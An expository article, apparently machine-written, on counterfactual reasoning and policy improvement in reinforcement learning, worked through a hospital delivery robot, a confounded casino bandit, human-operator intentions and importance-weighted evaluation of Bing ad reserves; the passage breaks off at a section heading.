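# Counterfactual reasoning in autonomous systems and policy improvement from counterfactual predictions

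## What it means to change a policy on a counterfactual prediction

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of an objective, can reason this way. For example, a robot, a driverless car or a program that selects advertisements can predict how an action it did not take would have turned out, and can act differently next time if the predicted result is better than the one it got. The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to improve its behaviour, and causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions.

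The weakness of changing a policy based on a counterfactual prediction is that the agent has not checked the prediction against its own experience, because nobody observes the outcome of an action the agent did not take.

### A robot with two corridors

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes for carrying blood samples to a hospital laboratory. The main corridor takes 100 seconds when it is clear and 120 when something is in the way, for an average of 108. The side corridor usually takes 80 seconds, but it takes 170 on the one trip in five when nurses are changing shift, for an average of 98. The robot always takes the main corridor because the technicians who installed it happened to drive it that way.

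A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation, or state. It may be deterministic, like the robot's, or it may give each action a probability. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, here minus one for every second. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks each reward for every step of delay, but γ can be 1 on a trip this short.

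The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy: −108 at the fork. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and goes back to its policy afterwards: −98 for the side corridor. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, here +10. A policy that keeps choosing actions worse, by the agent's own objective, than others open to it is maladaptive, and the robot's is maladaptive by ten seconds a trip. (The objective matters. If the hospital wants robots out of the side corridor for the patients' sake and the reward leaves that out, the habit is a good one and the reward is at fault.)

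Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a deterministic policy yields experience of only one action per state, and so no basis for comparing actions. After a thousand trips down the main corridor, the robot has a good estimate of the 108 but no information about the 98. It can get that information by trying the side corridor, which carries little risk here, though a similar experiment in medicine can do serious harm. Otherwise it needs a counterfactual model, which is any model that predicts the outcome of an action or policy that was not carried out.

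### Three what-if questions

People ask such a model different kinds of questions. Some are about one future action, such as "What will happen if I take the side corridor now?" Some are about an average over many trips, such as "How would a policy of always taking the side corridor have done last month?" Others are about a single episode whose result is already known, such as "This morning's trip took 120 seconds; how long would it have taken by the side corridor?"

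The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing (what one fact reveals about another), doing (the effects of actions) and imagining (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). The robot's questions about now and about last month's average belong to doing, since in each somebody sets the action and lets the corridors behave as they usually do. Its question about this morning belongs to imagining. Seeing answers none of the three, but agents most often have data from that level, namely records of actions that somebody else chose for their own reasons. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) that data from one level almost never settle the questions of a higher one without further assumptions.

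The gap between seeing and doing can be large. Suppose a porter sometimes sends the robot down the side corridor, but only when no shift is changing. The records then show 80 seconds for the side corridor, not 98. The shift change is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action taken and its outcome. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the two quantities side by side, with u for the hidden factor:

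- reward seen with the action: E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)
- reward when someone sets the action: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

Both sums run over the values of u and differ only in the last term. The sum based on the records weights each value of the hidden factor by how common it was when the porter chose the side corridor, which never happened during a shift change. But a robot that always goes that way will meet shift changes on a fifth of its trips.

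Confounding can even reverse the order of two actions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe physicians who give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and a second treatment to everybody else. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and patients recover if they are below 0.4 on the first treatment but only if they are below 0.2 on the second. In the records, nobody on the first treatment recovers, because all of them are too old, while a quarter of those on the second do. If everyone received the same treatment, 40 per cent would recover on the first and 20 per cent on the second. An agent that chose the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would therefore choose the worse one. In their framework, a change of policy is itself an intervention that replaces the mechanism that produced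 the actions with the new rule and leaves every other mechanism alone.

Off-policy evaluation means predicting how a target policy would perform from data recorded under a different behaviour policy. It does not need a model of the corridors if the behaviour policy chose actions partly at random with known probabilities, because one can then reweight the records.

Pearl thinks most work in reinforcement learning has overlooked a second gap, between doing and imagining. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin flip correctly and loses one for guessing wrong. Guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so no experiment will find a difference between the two actions. Yet a player who has just won knows for certain that the other guess would have lost.

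### Working out a single episode

To answer a question about one episode, a model has to separate what the agent did from everything else that happened. A structural causal model does this with four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables the model explains; a function for each explained variable that computes it from its causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are the noise, which here means everything in an episode that the agent's actions do not influence.

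For the robot, let S = 1 if a shift is changing (probability 0.2) and B = 1 if a bed stands in the main corridor (probability 0.25, independent of S). The explained variables are the choice of corridor, which under the present habit is always "main", and the trip time T:

- main corridor: T = 100 + 20 if S = 1 or B = 1 (or both), otherwise T = 100
- side corridor: T = 80 + 90 · S

This morning the robot took the main corridor and needed 120 seconds. The computation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

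1. **Infer the noise from what happened.** A trip of 120 seconds has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. A shift change always produces one. The probability that a shift was changing this morning is therefore 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, up from 0.2 before the trip.
2. **Replace the action.** Strike out the habit and put "side" in its place. The functions stay as they are, and so does the updated noise.
3. **Predict.** The side corridor would have taken 80 seconds with probability 0.5 and 170 with probability 0.5, which is 125 on average.

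So this morning the side corridor would probably have been five seconds slower, although it is ten seconds faster in general. If the trip had taken 100 seconds, no shift could have been changing, and the side corridor would have taken exactly 80.

These single-episode answers are consistent with the averages. The six trips in ten that take 100 seconds would have taken 80 by the side corridor, and the four that take 120 would have taken 125. The counterfactual times average 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 125 = 98 seconds, which matches the figure for always taking the side corridor. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in general that, if the model is right, averaging counterfactual predictions over the episodes that really occur gives the effect of the intervention.

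Buesing and colleagues' reason for starting from real episodes, rather than simulating from scratch, is that models are usually wrong, and often wrong about the noise in particular. Suppose the robot's model wrongly puts the probability of a shift change at one half for each trip. Simulating trips from scratch with this model gives a prediction of 125 seconds for the side corridor. Starting from the robot's real trips gives about 109, because six in ten of them took 100 seconds, which rules out a shift change on those trips. The second prediction is still wrong, but using the real trips removes more than half of the error.

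The method's answer depends on the functions and on how the noise variables are related, and averages do not determine these. Pearl shows this with a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen, where two fair coins decide whether each is present. If there is no fire and the coins are independent, striking a match would have started one with probability one third, but if the second coin always copies the first, that probability is zero. Experiments that set one factor at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because striking a match or supplying oxygen starts a fire half the time in both. Researchers disagree about how far data can settle such questions.

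### From a better action to a better policy

Suppose the robot has its action values, from whatever source. The licence to act on them is the policy improvement theorem. Let π be the old policy and π′ a new one, and suppose that in every state

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s).

Then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state: the new policy is nowhere worse than the old.

Policy improvement needs a proof because the action value Q^π is the return for deviating from the old policy once and then following it again, whereas the new policy deviates at every step. The proof replaces the old policy one step at a time. By assumption, deviating at the first state and then reverting does not lower the return. Reverting means collecting the old policy's value at the next state, but deviating there does not lower the return either, and the same argument applies at each later step. A robot with twenty forks on its route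 can therefore evaluate each fork as though it would behave as before at the other nineteen, and then change all twenty together. Gammelli and colleagues use this result to build the standard algorithm, policy iteration, which evaluates the policy, switches to the action with the highest action value in every state, and repeats. When no switch improves the policy any further, the policy is optimal.

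All of this assumes that the robot has the true action values. Suppose the hospital changes its rota so that half of all trips coincide with a shift change. The side corridor now takes 125 seconds on average and the main corridor 112.5. A robot still using the old figures will switch to the side corridor, making each trip 12.5 seconds longer than necessary on average. It will detect this error because it can time its trips there. But if a robot wrongly estimates that the side corridor is slow, the error can last forever, because the robot never goes there and so never collects the evidence to correct it.

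*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a 1994 theorem by Satinder Singh and Richard Yee that bounds the loss from acting on inaccurate value estimates. If the estimates of the optimal state values are off by at most ε everywhere, a policy that picks the action that looks best under them loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ) compared with the best policy, where γ is the discount factor. In a single choice, the error can raise the estimated value of the wrong action by γε and lower that of the right one by γε. The same loss can recur at the next step, discounted by γ, so the total loss L satisfies L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times ε. This is a worst case, but it shows how a small error per state can grow over a long task. Comparable bounds exist for errors in a model of the environment.

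### Three ways to revise

The simplest revision is to switch at once to the action with the highest predicted value. No other single-step change is better if the values are exact. The drawback with estimated values is that a predicted gain of a tenth of a second changes the robot's behaviour as completely as a gain of ten seconds.

A gentler way is to shift probability gradually. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become somewhat more likely. One widely used update multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(A/η), where A is the advantage and a larger η makes the changes smaller, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a robot already uses the side corridor on one trip in ten, the advantages are +9 for the side corridor and −1 for the main one. With η = 10, the side corridor's share rises from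 10 to 23 per cent. If the prediction was wrong, the next batch of trips can reverse the change. This rule doesn't help the robot with the fixed habit, because any multiple of a zero probability is still zero.

Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, changes the policy gradually in a different way. For each action, the agent keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the one it took. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total. Over ten typical trips, the side corridor's total regret is 6 × 20 − 4 × 5 = 100 seconds. If a third route, by the lift, had a total of 50 seconds, the robot would next take the side corridor with probability two thirds and the lift with probability one third.

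Poker programs have taken this idea furthest. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published counterfactual regret minimisation in 2007, a method that runs regret matching separately at every decision point of a game. The program plays both seats. At each decision point, it computes what folding, calling or raising would have earned if play then continued under the current strategies. It weights the result by the probability that the cards and the other seat's play would lead to that point if the program played to reach it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant in 2015 to compute a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em. Poker is a favourable case because its rules supply an exact model, which hospitals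 lack. The rules fix the deck and the payoffs, and the program sets the other seat's strategy itself, so there is no hidden confounder and no function to estimate.

A cautious agent changes its policy only if the predicted gain exceeds a chosen multiple of its standard error. If the robot requires two standard errors and predicts a gain of ten seconds, it switches when the standard error is four seconds but not when it is six. Lowering the predicted value of actions in proportion to the uncertainty about them is called pessimism. It protects against the worst errors, but it also favours whatever the agent already does, good or bad, because the agent is always least certain about the actions it never takes.

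In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) take a middle course between gradual and cautious updates. They keep the multiplying update but first shrink each predicted advantage, multiplying it by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimation error and τ² is the spread of true advantages expected beforehand. If the two are equal for the side corridor, its predicted advantage is halved, and its share rises from 10 to 16 per cent instead of 23. The researchers tested the rule in twenty grid mazes, computing exact action values and then adding random errors of known size. After forty rounds, it had outperformed immediate switching, the unshrunk update and an older conservative method. In 9×9 Go, it raised the strength of an AlphaZero-type program, which learns by playing itself, by 108 Elo points.

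In the mazes, subtracting a multiple of the standard error, the usual form of pessimism, did not help. But the test favored bold methods, because the errors averaged zero, were independent in each round and shrank over time, so a better estimate soon followed a bad step. An agent would not get this correction if its model made the same mistake every time or if it could change its policy only once.

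### Why the best-looking action looks too good

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that action's value, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent will pick the action with the most positive error, and on average that action will look 1.54 better than it is. The chance that the agent doesn't overestimate it is one in 1,024, because all ten errors would have to be zero or negative. If the robot compares ten routes that all take 108 seconds, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 seconds, the route it picks will seem on average 7.7 seconds faster than it is.

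The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to about 2.5 with a hundred, which is a problem for any method that searches through thousands of policies. It is smaller when the actions' true values differ by much more than the errors, because the action with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. In tasks with many steps, the overstatement also spreads. Q-learning, a common algorithm, bases the value of each state on the highest estimated value in the next state, so one inflated estimate inflates the estimates for earlier states. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed as a remedy in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates from separate data, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value.

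The cautious rule needs an adjustment for the same reason. If a single worthless alternative has a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent ones passes is 40 per cent. Shrinking the estimates, as Oren and colleagues do, corrects the bias if the assumed spread of true advantages is about right. When data are plentiful, a simpler solution is to estimate the winner again from trips that were not used to choose it. For the ten identical routes, this second estimate averages 108 seconds, so the apparent gain disappears.

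## The casino experiment, where an agent treats its own impulse as evidence

The delivery robot's habit was bad only because the technicians happened to drive it down the slower corridor. A habit can also be bad because its trigger lowers the reward for the habitual action. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino that works this way. A gambler cannot tell what is driving his choices, but he knows which choice he is about to make, and he can use that knowledge to triple his winnings.

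### The greedy casino

The casino has two slot machines. Its owners have learned to predict which one a gambler will play by combining whether the gambler is drunk with whether the lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers do not realise that either affects them. When Bareinboim and colleagues retold the story in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, they added the explanation that sober gamblers are shy and move away from a blinking machine, while drunk ones are drawn to it. The owners install sensors that detect drunkenness, and they set the chances of winning accordingly.

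| Situation | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so the average winnings are easy to compute:

- following the impulse: (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15 per cent
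- always playing machine 1: (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30 per cent
- always playing machine 2: (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30 per cent
- playing the machine the impulse did not favour: (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45 per cent

Choosing by coin flip also wins 30 per cent of the time, which is the legal minimum. When state inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, they find a winning rate of exactly 30 per cent and clear the casino, even though customers who choose their own machines still win only 15 per cent of the time.

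### Why the inspectors' experiment misses the best policy

The inspectors correctly measure what each machine pays to a gambler sent there by a coin. Randomising makes the machine he plays independent of his impulse, but nobody records the impulse. The results therefore cover only policies that ignore it, and all of those policies win at the same rate. A gambler who plays machine 1 with probability p wins at a rate of 0.30p + 0.30(1 − p), which is 0.30 for every p.

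The same experiment would have exposed the casino if the inspectors had asked each gambler which machine he was heading for before they flipped the coin. Among gamblers heading for machine 1, that machine would have paid 15 per cent and the other 45 per cent.

With only two machines, the inspectors could work this out afterwards by combining their results with records of ordinary play. Half of all gamblers head for each machine, and those who head for machine 2 and play it win 15 per cent of the time. If q is the rate at which machine 2 would pay the gamblers heading for machine 1, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. The inspectors need both sources because the two machines look identical in either one alone.

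### Pausing before the action

The 2015 paper turns this into a rule for making decisions.

1. **Note the intended action.** The agent lets its usual process produce a choice, say machine 1, and stops before carrying it out.
2. **Treat the intention as evidence.** A gambler heading for machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. He does not need to know this, or even that drunkenness and lights matter.
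3. **Estimate the payoff of every action, given that intention.** On such occasions machine 1 pays (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 per cent and machine 2 pays (50 + 40) / 2 = 45.
4. **Take the action with the highest estimate.** Here it is machine 2. In another casino it might be the machine he was heading for anyway.

An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is the reward. Under this rule, the agent instead chooses the action with the highest E[Y_a | X = x′], the average reward that a would bring on the occasions when the agent's natural choice is x′. Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "counterfactual policy" for a policy that takes the intended action as an input.

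The quantity is counterfactual because it describes how people who would naturally play one machine would have done on another. Normally nobody can measure it, but the pause makes that possible because the intention has already formed while every machine is still available. In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) proved that an agent can estimate the quantity for any number of actions by randomising its choices separately within each intention.

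### What the simulations found

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. One standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible winning rates for each machine, draws a value at random from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. Bareinboim and colleagues tested three versions of it and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. They measured cumulative regret, the winnings lost compared with a player who can see the drunkenness and the lights.

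They tried a second set of payoffs, which they called "paradoxical switching". In that game, machine 1 wins 40 per cent of the time in ordinary play and machine 2 wins 15 per cent, but in a randomised experiment machine 2 does slightly better, winning 37.5 per cent of the time to machine 1's 35. The best policy is again to always go against the impulse, which wins 45 per cent of the time.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret, greedy casino | Regret, paradoxical switching |
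|---|---|---|
| Ignores the impulse | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the impulse as a clue | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts from records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure follows from the payoffs, since an agent that wins 30 per cent of the time instead of 45 wins 150 fewer times in 1,000 rounds. In the greedy casino, using the impulse as a clue accounts by itself for about 93 per cent of the improvement. The last version also began with good estimates of what following the impulse pays, and it scaled down the draws for whichever machine looked worse, so it settled on the better one sooner.

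The reviewers of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* were not sure how much of this was new. In the reviews on the website of NIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, one objected that if an agent can observe its intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a bandit problem with a clue available in each round. The same reviewer asked why only the last version got to use the records. Another pointed out that a program could relabel its options as "follow the impulse" and "oppose it" and would quickly learn to oppose it.

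The researchers agreed that an ordinary contextual method works once the intention is among its inputs. They claimed credit for separating the intended action from the executed one, and for showing how an agent can use easily obtained records of other people's play. That seems fair. The simulations show that the impulse is valuable in games designed to make it valuable, but not that an agent needs a new kind of learning algorithm to exploit it.

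### Four machines and three kinds of data

When there are more than two options, an agent that opposes its impulse must still choose among the others. Forney and colleagues enlarged the casino to four machines. Each combination of drunkenness and lights draws gamblers to a different machine. They win 20 per cent of the time on that machine and 30, 50 and 60 per cent on the other three, in an order that depends on the combination. Every machine pays out 40 per cent of the time in a randomised experiment, but an agent that knows the best alternative for each intention wins 60 per cent of the time.

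The records and the experiment together are no longer enough to determine the answer. Machine B, for example, pays 40 per cent on average over the four intentions, and 20 per cent to the gamblers who intended to play it. The figures for the other three intentions must therefore add up to 140, but many combinations do. The agent has to try machine B under different intentions to find out more.

The agent does not have to try every combination of impulse and machine, though. Suppose it has learned that machine B pays 30 per cent when it was heading for C and 50 per cent when it was heading for D. Then B must pay 4 × 40 − 20 − 30 − 50 = 60 per cent when the agent was heading for A, even if it has never played that combination. The researchers' program averages deductions like this one with the results of its own trials, giving more weight to the less variable estimates.

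Over 3,000 rounds, combining the data this way reduced regret compared with the 2015 method, from 65.0 to 42.2 in the four-machine casino and from 64.7 to 36.9 in a four-machine version of paradoxical switching. These reductions are useful but small compared with the gain from using the intention at all, because an agent that ignored its intention and kept winning only 40 per cent of the time would miss about 600 wins in the same casino.

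The deduction also magnifies errors, so if the experimental average for machine B is off by one percentage point, the deduced figure is off by four. The records help only if other gamblers' impulses have the same causes as the agent's own. For example, a sober newcomer who always prefers the machine nearest the door would learn nothing useful about his own intentions from the records.

### Using a human operator's intention

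Most programs have no impulses of this kind, but many work alongside people who do. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies a machine that takes over decisions from a human operator and uses the operator's intended action as information.

In their example, a physician regularly measures a patient's hormone level and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth also influence the decision and affect how well the treatment works. The hospital wants to automate the decision, but for privacy reasons the machine has no access to mood or wealth. It has an exact model of how the patient's health responds to treatment.

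The physician in this example is systematically wrong. When the hormone level is low, her choice leads to good health on 25 per cent of visits, while the opposite choice would do so on 85 per cent. When the level is high, the figures are 15 and 75 per cent. A machine that ignores her choice achieves good health on 55 per cent of visits at the low level and 45 per cent at the high one, whichever treatment it picks. It can improve its results only through the treatment's effect on the next hormone level, which helps little.

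In simulation, the physician earned a total reward of about 4,650, random treatment earned 12,150, and the best policy that ignored her earned 12,160. The best policy that used her intended treatment as an input earned 19,650. So a machine can gain a great deal from the advice of someone who does worse than chance, if the advice reflects something the machine cannot observe.

Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the best policy with access to the operator's intention is never worse than the best policy without it. A machine that knows the intention can always ignore it, so it can still follow any policy available to a machine that doesn't. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the same result for single choices and for sequences of decisions.

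This guarantee compares the best policies of each kind and does not cover how much data it takes to find them. With ten actions and no other information, an agent that ignores intentions must estimate ten averages, while one that uses them must estimate a hundred. The model also assumes the operator's way of choosing never changes. A physician who noticed that the machine always reversed her orders might start ordering the opposite of what she wanted, and the machine's policy would then do harm.

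Asking a person every time also defeats much of the purpose of automation, so the researchers computed policies that may consult the physician for only a limited share of the running time. The total reward was about 13,000 with a limit of 10 per cent, 15,600 with 50 per cent, and 18,700 with 90 per cent. In this example, the benefit grew roughly in proportion to the amount of consultation.

### When the intention carries no information

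Zhang and Bareinboim also proved that a machine can ignore an operator's advice without loss if the operator's choice depends only on things the machine can also see. Bareinboim and colleagues state more generally that an agent can ignore its own impulse when there is no hidden confounder. The action it intends is then independent of what each action would yield, so the best counterfactual policy does no better than the best ordinary one. For instance, if each casino machine paid out at the same rate for every gambler, a gambler could learn nothing about his chances from his impulse. Sorting his results by impulse would only leave fewer trials for each estimate.

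In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that agents that learn from their own experience are normally in this position, because they observe the causes of their own actions and so no hidden factor can influence both their actions and their rewards. Their example is a hockey player who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if he is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit, and each player independently has a 50% chance of being healthy. The player knows his own health, and when he is healthy and close, half his shots go in, which is also the chance that his next one will.

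A coach who cannot see the player's health also sees half the shots from close range go in. But if he orders a player to shoot from there, the chance of a goal is only one in four, because the player may be injured. Health is a hidden confounder in the coach's data but not in the player's.

Schulte and Poupart divide counterfactual questions into two kinds. A what-if question asks about a different action without using the result, as in "What if I had shot instead of passing?" A hindsight question also uses the result, as in "I failed to score. What if I had shot?" They prove that if an agent observes all the causes of its actions, it can answer its what-if questions with ordinary conditional probabilities. The player can look up how often he scored when he shot in the same situation. His choice to pass this time adds no information, because the situation he observed already includes everything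 that caused it.

The casino does not contradict this, because the gambler does not observe the causes of his impulse and so the premise fails. His intended action therefore adds a great deal, even though he learns from his own experience. Once he records the impulse and lets a program make the final choice from that record, the premise holds again, because the program's inputs include everything that determines its action. The winning rate of machine 2 when he was heading for machine 1 is then an ordinary conditional probability, which an ordinary contextual method can learn.

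The two accounts agree on when an agent's intention is useful evidence but disagree about how often this happens. Bareinboim and colleagues cite psychological research on unconscious influences to argue that the casino is far from contrived. Schulte and Poupart have in mind programs such as one that plays video games, which computes each action from inputs it can store. Their argument is convincing for such programs, but it gives no reason to discard the intention of a human operator, who may be responding to things that no sensor records.

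An agent cannot answer hindsight questions from conditional probabilities alone, even if it observes everything that influences its actions. The delivery robot could drive each corridor a thousand times and learn both sets of trip times perfectly, but it still could not work out that the side corridor would have taken 125 seconds on the morning of the 120-second trip. That figure depends on how often both corridors are slow at once, which the robot cannot observe because each trip uses only one corridor.

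An agent can often do without such answers. The policy improvement theorem requires only action values, which are averages over what would happen if the agent took a given action, so a robot that can safely try both corridors will find the faster one by ordinary reinforcement learning. Hindsight becomes useful when experience is scarce and the agent must learn more from each episode.

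## Ad placement at Bing, where a new policy is estimated from randomised logs

Engineers working on a search engine's advertising system can think of far more changes than they can test. At Microsoft's Bing, a controlled experiment on a single change typically took a couple of months, and the engineers had to build the change in full first. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) instead added some randomness to the system's decisions, recorded the results once, and used the records to estimate how well many different policies would have performed.

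When a user types in a query, Bing holds an auction among advertisers. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated probability that the user will click. The ads with the highest scores get the most prominent positions, called the mainline, if they also meet a minimum score called the reserve. Other ads go to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. A higher reserve therefore means fewer ads in the mainline.

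### Why ordinary logs mislead

Bottou and colleagues considered adding the estimated click probability of the top mainline ad to the inputs Bing's click model used to predict clicks on the second. They sampled 2,000 pages on which the top ad's estimate was below 15 per cent and 2,000 on which it was higher, and counted clicks on the second ad.

| Top ad's estimate | Click rate of second ad, all pages | Pages where second ad's estimate was low | Pages where second ad's estimate was high |
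|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| High | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Across all pages, users click on the second ad more often when the top ad is a strong one. But when the pages are split by whether the second ad's own estimate is high or low, users in both groups click on it less often below a strong top ad. The result reverses because a quarter of the pages with a strong top ad also have a strong second ad, compared with 9 per cent of the other pages. The likely cause is the user's intention. People who want to buy something click on ads in every position, and their queries raise both estimates.

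The split figures suggest that a strong top ad draws clicks away from the ad below it. Bottou and colleagues do not fully trust these figures either, because the second ad's estimate only roughly indicates what the user wants, and another hidden confounder could reverse the result again. Even if the figures are right, they do not show whether Bing should change the model. A more accurate model would lower the scores of second ads on commercial queries, so more of those ads would miss the reserve and drop to the sidebar, and Bing could lose money.

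### Reweighting the records

If the system makes part of its decision at random, the user's intention cannot influence that part. The records then allow a fair estimate for other policies. Let x be everything about a page before the decision, including the user's intention, and let a be the action and Y the number of clicks. Write μ(a | x) for the probability of the action under the behaviour policy and π(a | x) for its probability under the target policy. The value of the target policy is

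Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · E[Y | x, a] = Σ P(x) · μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · E[Y | x, a]

where the right-hand side only multiplies and divides by μ. But the right-hand side is also an average over pages served under the behaviour policy, with each page's clicks multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. That ratio is the importance weight, w. With n recorded pages, the estimate is therefore

(1/n) Σ wᵢ · yᵢ

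The weight depends only on the probabilities that the engineers programmed. It doesn't include P(x), the mix of users and intentions, or E[Y | x, a], the way users respond to ads, neither of which anyone at Bing knows. Bottou and colleagues write the whole system as a structural causal model with eight equations, from the user's intention to the revenue, and every equation that a change doesn't alter cancels out of the weight in the same way.

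Suppose an engine uses its normal reserve with probability 0.8 and a low reserve with probability 0.2, and the target policy would use them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The weight is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for a page with the normal reserve and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for a page with the low one.

| Page | Reserve | Clicks | Weight | Weight × clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Normal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
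| 3 | Normal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Normal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Low | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 4, so the estimate is 4 / 5 = 0.8 clicks per page, compared with 0.6 in the records. Most of the estimate comes from page 5, and it would have been 0.2 if that user had not clicked. If the engine had never used the low reserve, no weight could have made up for the missing records. The method therefore requires overlap, which means that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the target policy would take.

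### The reserve experiment

For each page in the experiment, Bing multiplied all the mainline reserves by the same random number. These multipliers averaged 1, and 95 per cent of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. Bing recorded 22 million result pages this way over five weeks.

Bottou and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the average multiplier had been different. For reserves 18 per cent lower, the weight of a page is the probability density of its multiplier when the average is 0.82, divided by the density when the average is 1. A page served with a multiplier of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.19, one served with 0.5 gets 3.4, and one served with 1.5 gets 0.30.

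The researchers predicted mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page for a range of reserve levels. As a check, Bing served a second group of pages during the same weeks with reserves about 18 per cent lower, and all three measurements closely matched the predictions. Comparison with a third group, served without randomisation, showed that randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of mainline ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

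An 18 per cent cut is an easy test because it lies well inside the range the multipliers covered. The uncertainty grew sharply outside that range. Within it, engineers can use the same records to estimate the effects of policies that nobody had in mind when Bing collected them. For example, the reserve could depend on the query, so that "car insurance" gets a different one from a query with little commercial value.

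### Too little data or too little exploration

Large weights make an estimate unstable, because a few rare pages can count for more than thousands of ordinary ones. Bottou and colleagues therefore clip the weights, setting any weight above a chosen maximum to zero. They got consistent results by setting the maximum at the fifth-largest weight in the data.

Clipping makes the estimate too low, but the engineers can calculate the largest possible shortfall. Importance weights should average 1, so if the clipped weights average 0.9, the remaining records represent 90 per cent of what the target policy would do. The other 10 per cent could have produced anything from no clicks to the maximum possible.

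In the five-page example, a maximum weight of 2 removes page 5. The estimate falls to 0.2 clicks per page and the average weight falls to 0.4. If no page can receive more than one click, the missing 60 per cent of the policy adds between 0 and 0.6 clicks per page. Ignoring sampling error, the true value therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

Bottou and colleagues call this range the inner confidence interval. It is wide when the behaviour policy has explored too little. Collecting more pages in the same way will not narrow it much, so the engineers have to use the low reserve more often. The outer confidence interval covers the sampling error in the clipped estimate and shrinks as the number of pages grows.

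Knowledge of how the system works can also narrow the inner interval. Users see the ads but not the reserve, so two reserves that lead to the same ads have the same effect on clicks. Suppose a page would have shown the same ads with any multiplier from 0.7 to 1.3. Its weight for the 18 per cent cut could be anything from 0.41 to 1.60, depending on the multiplier drawn. If the engineers instead divide the probability of showing those ads under the target policy by the probability under the behaviour policy, the weight is 0.86 for any multiplier in that range. With such weights, the researchers could accurately predict the effects of a much wider range of reserves from the same data.

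### Leaving out how people react

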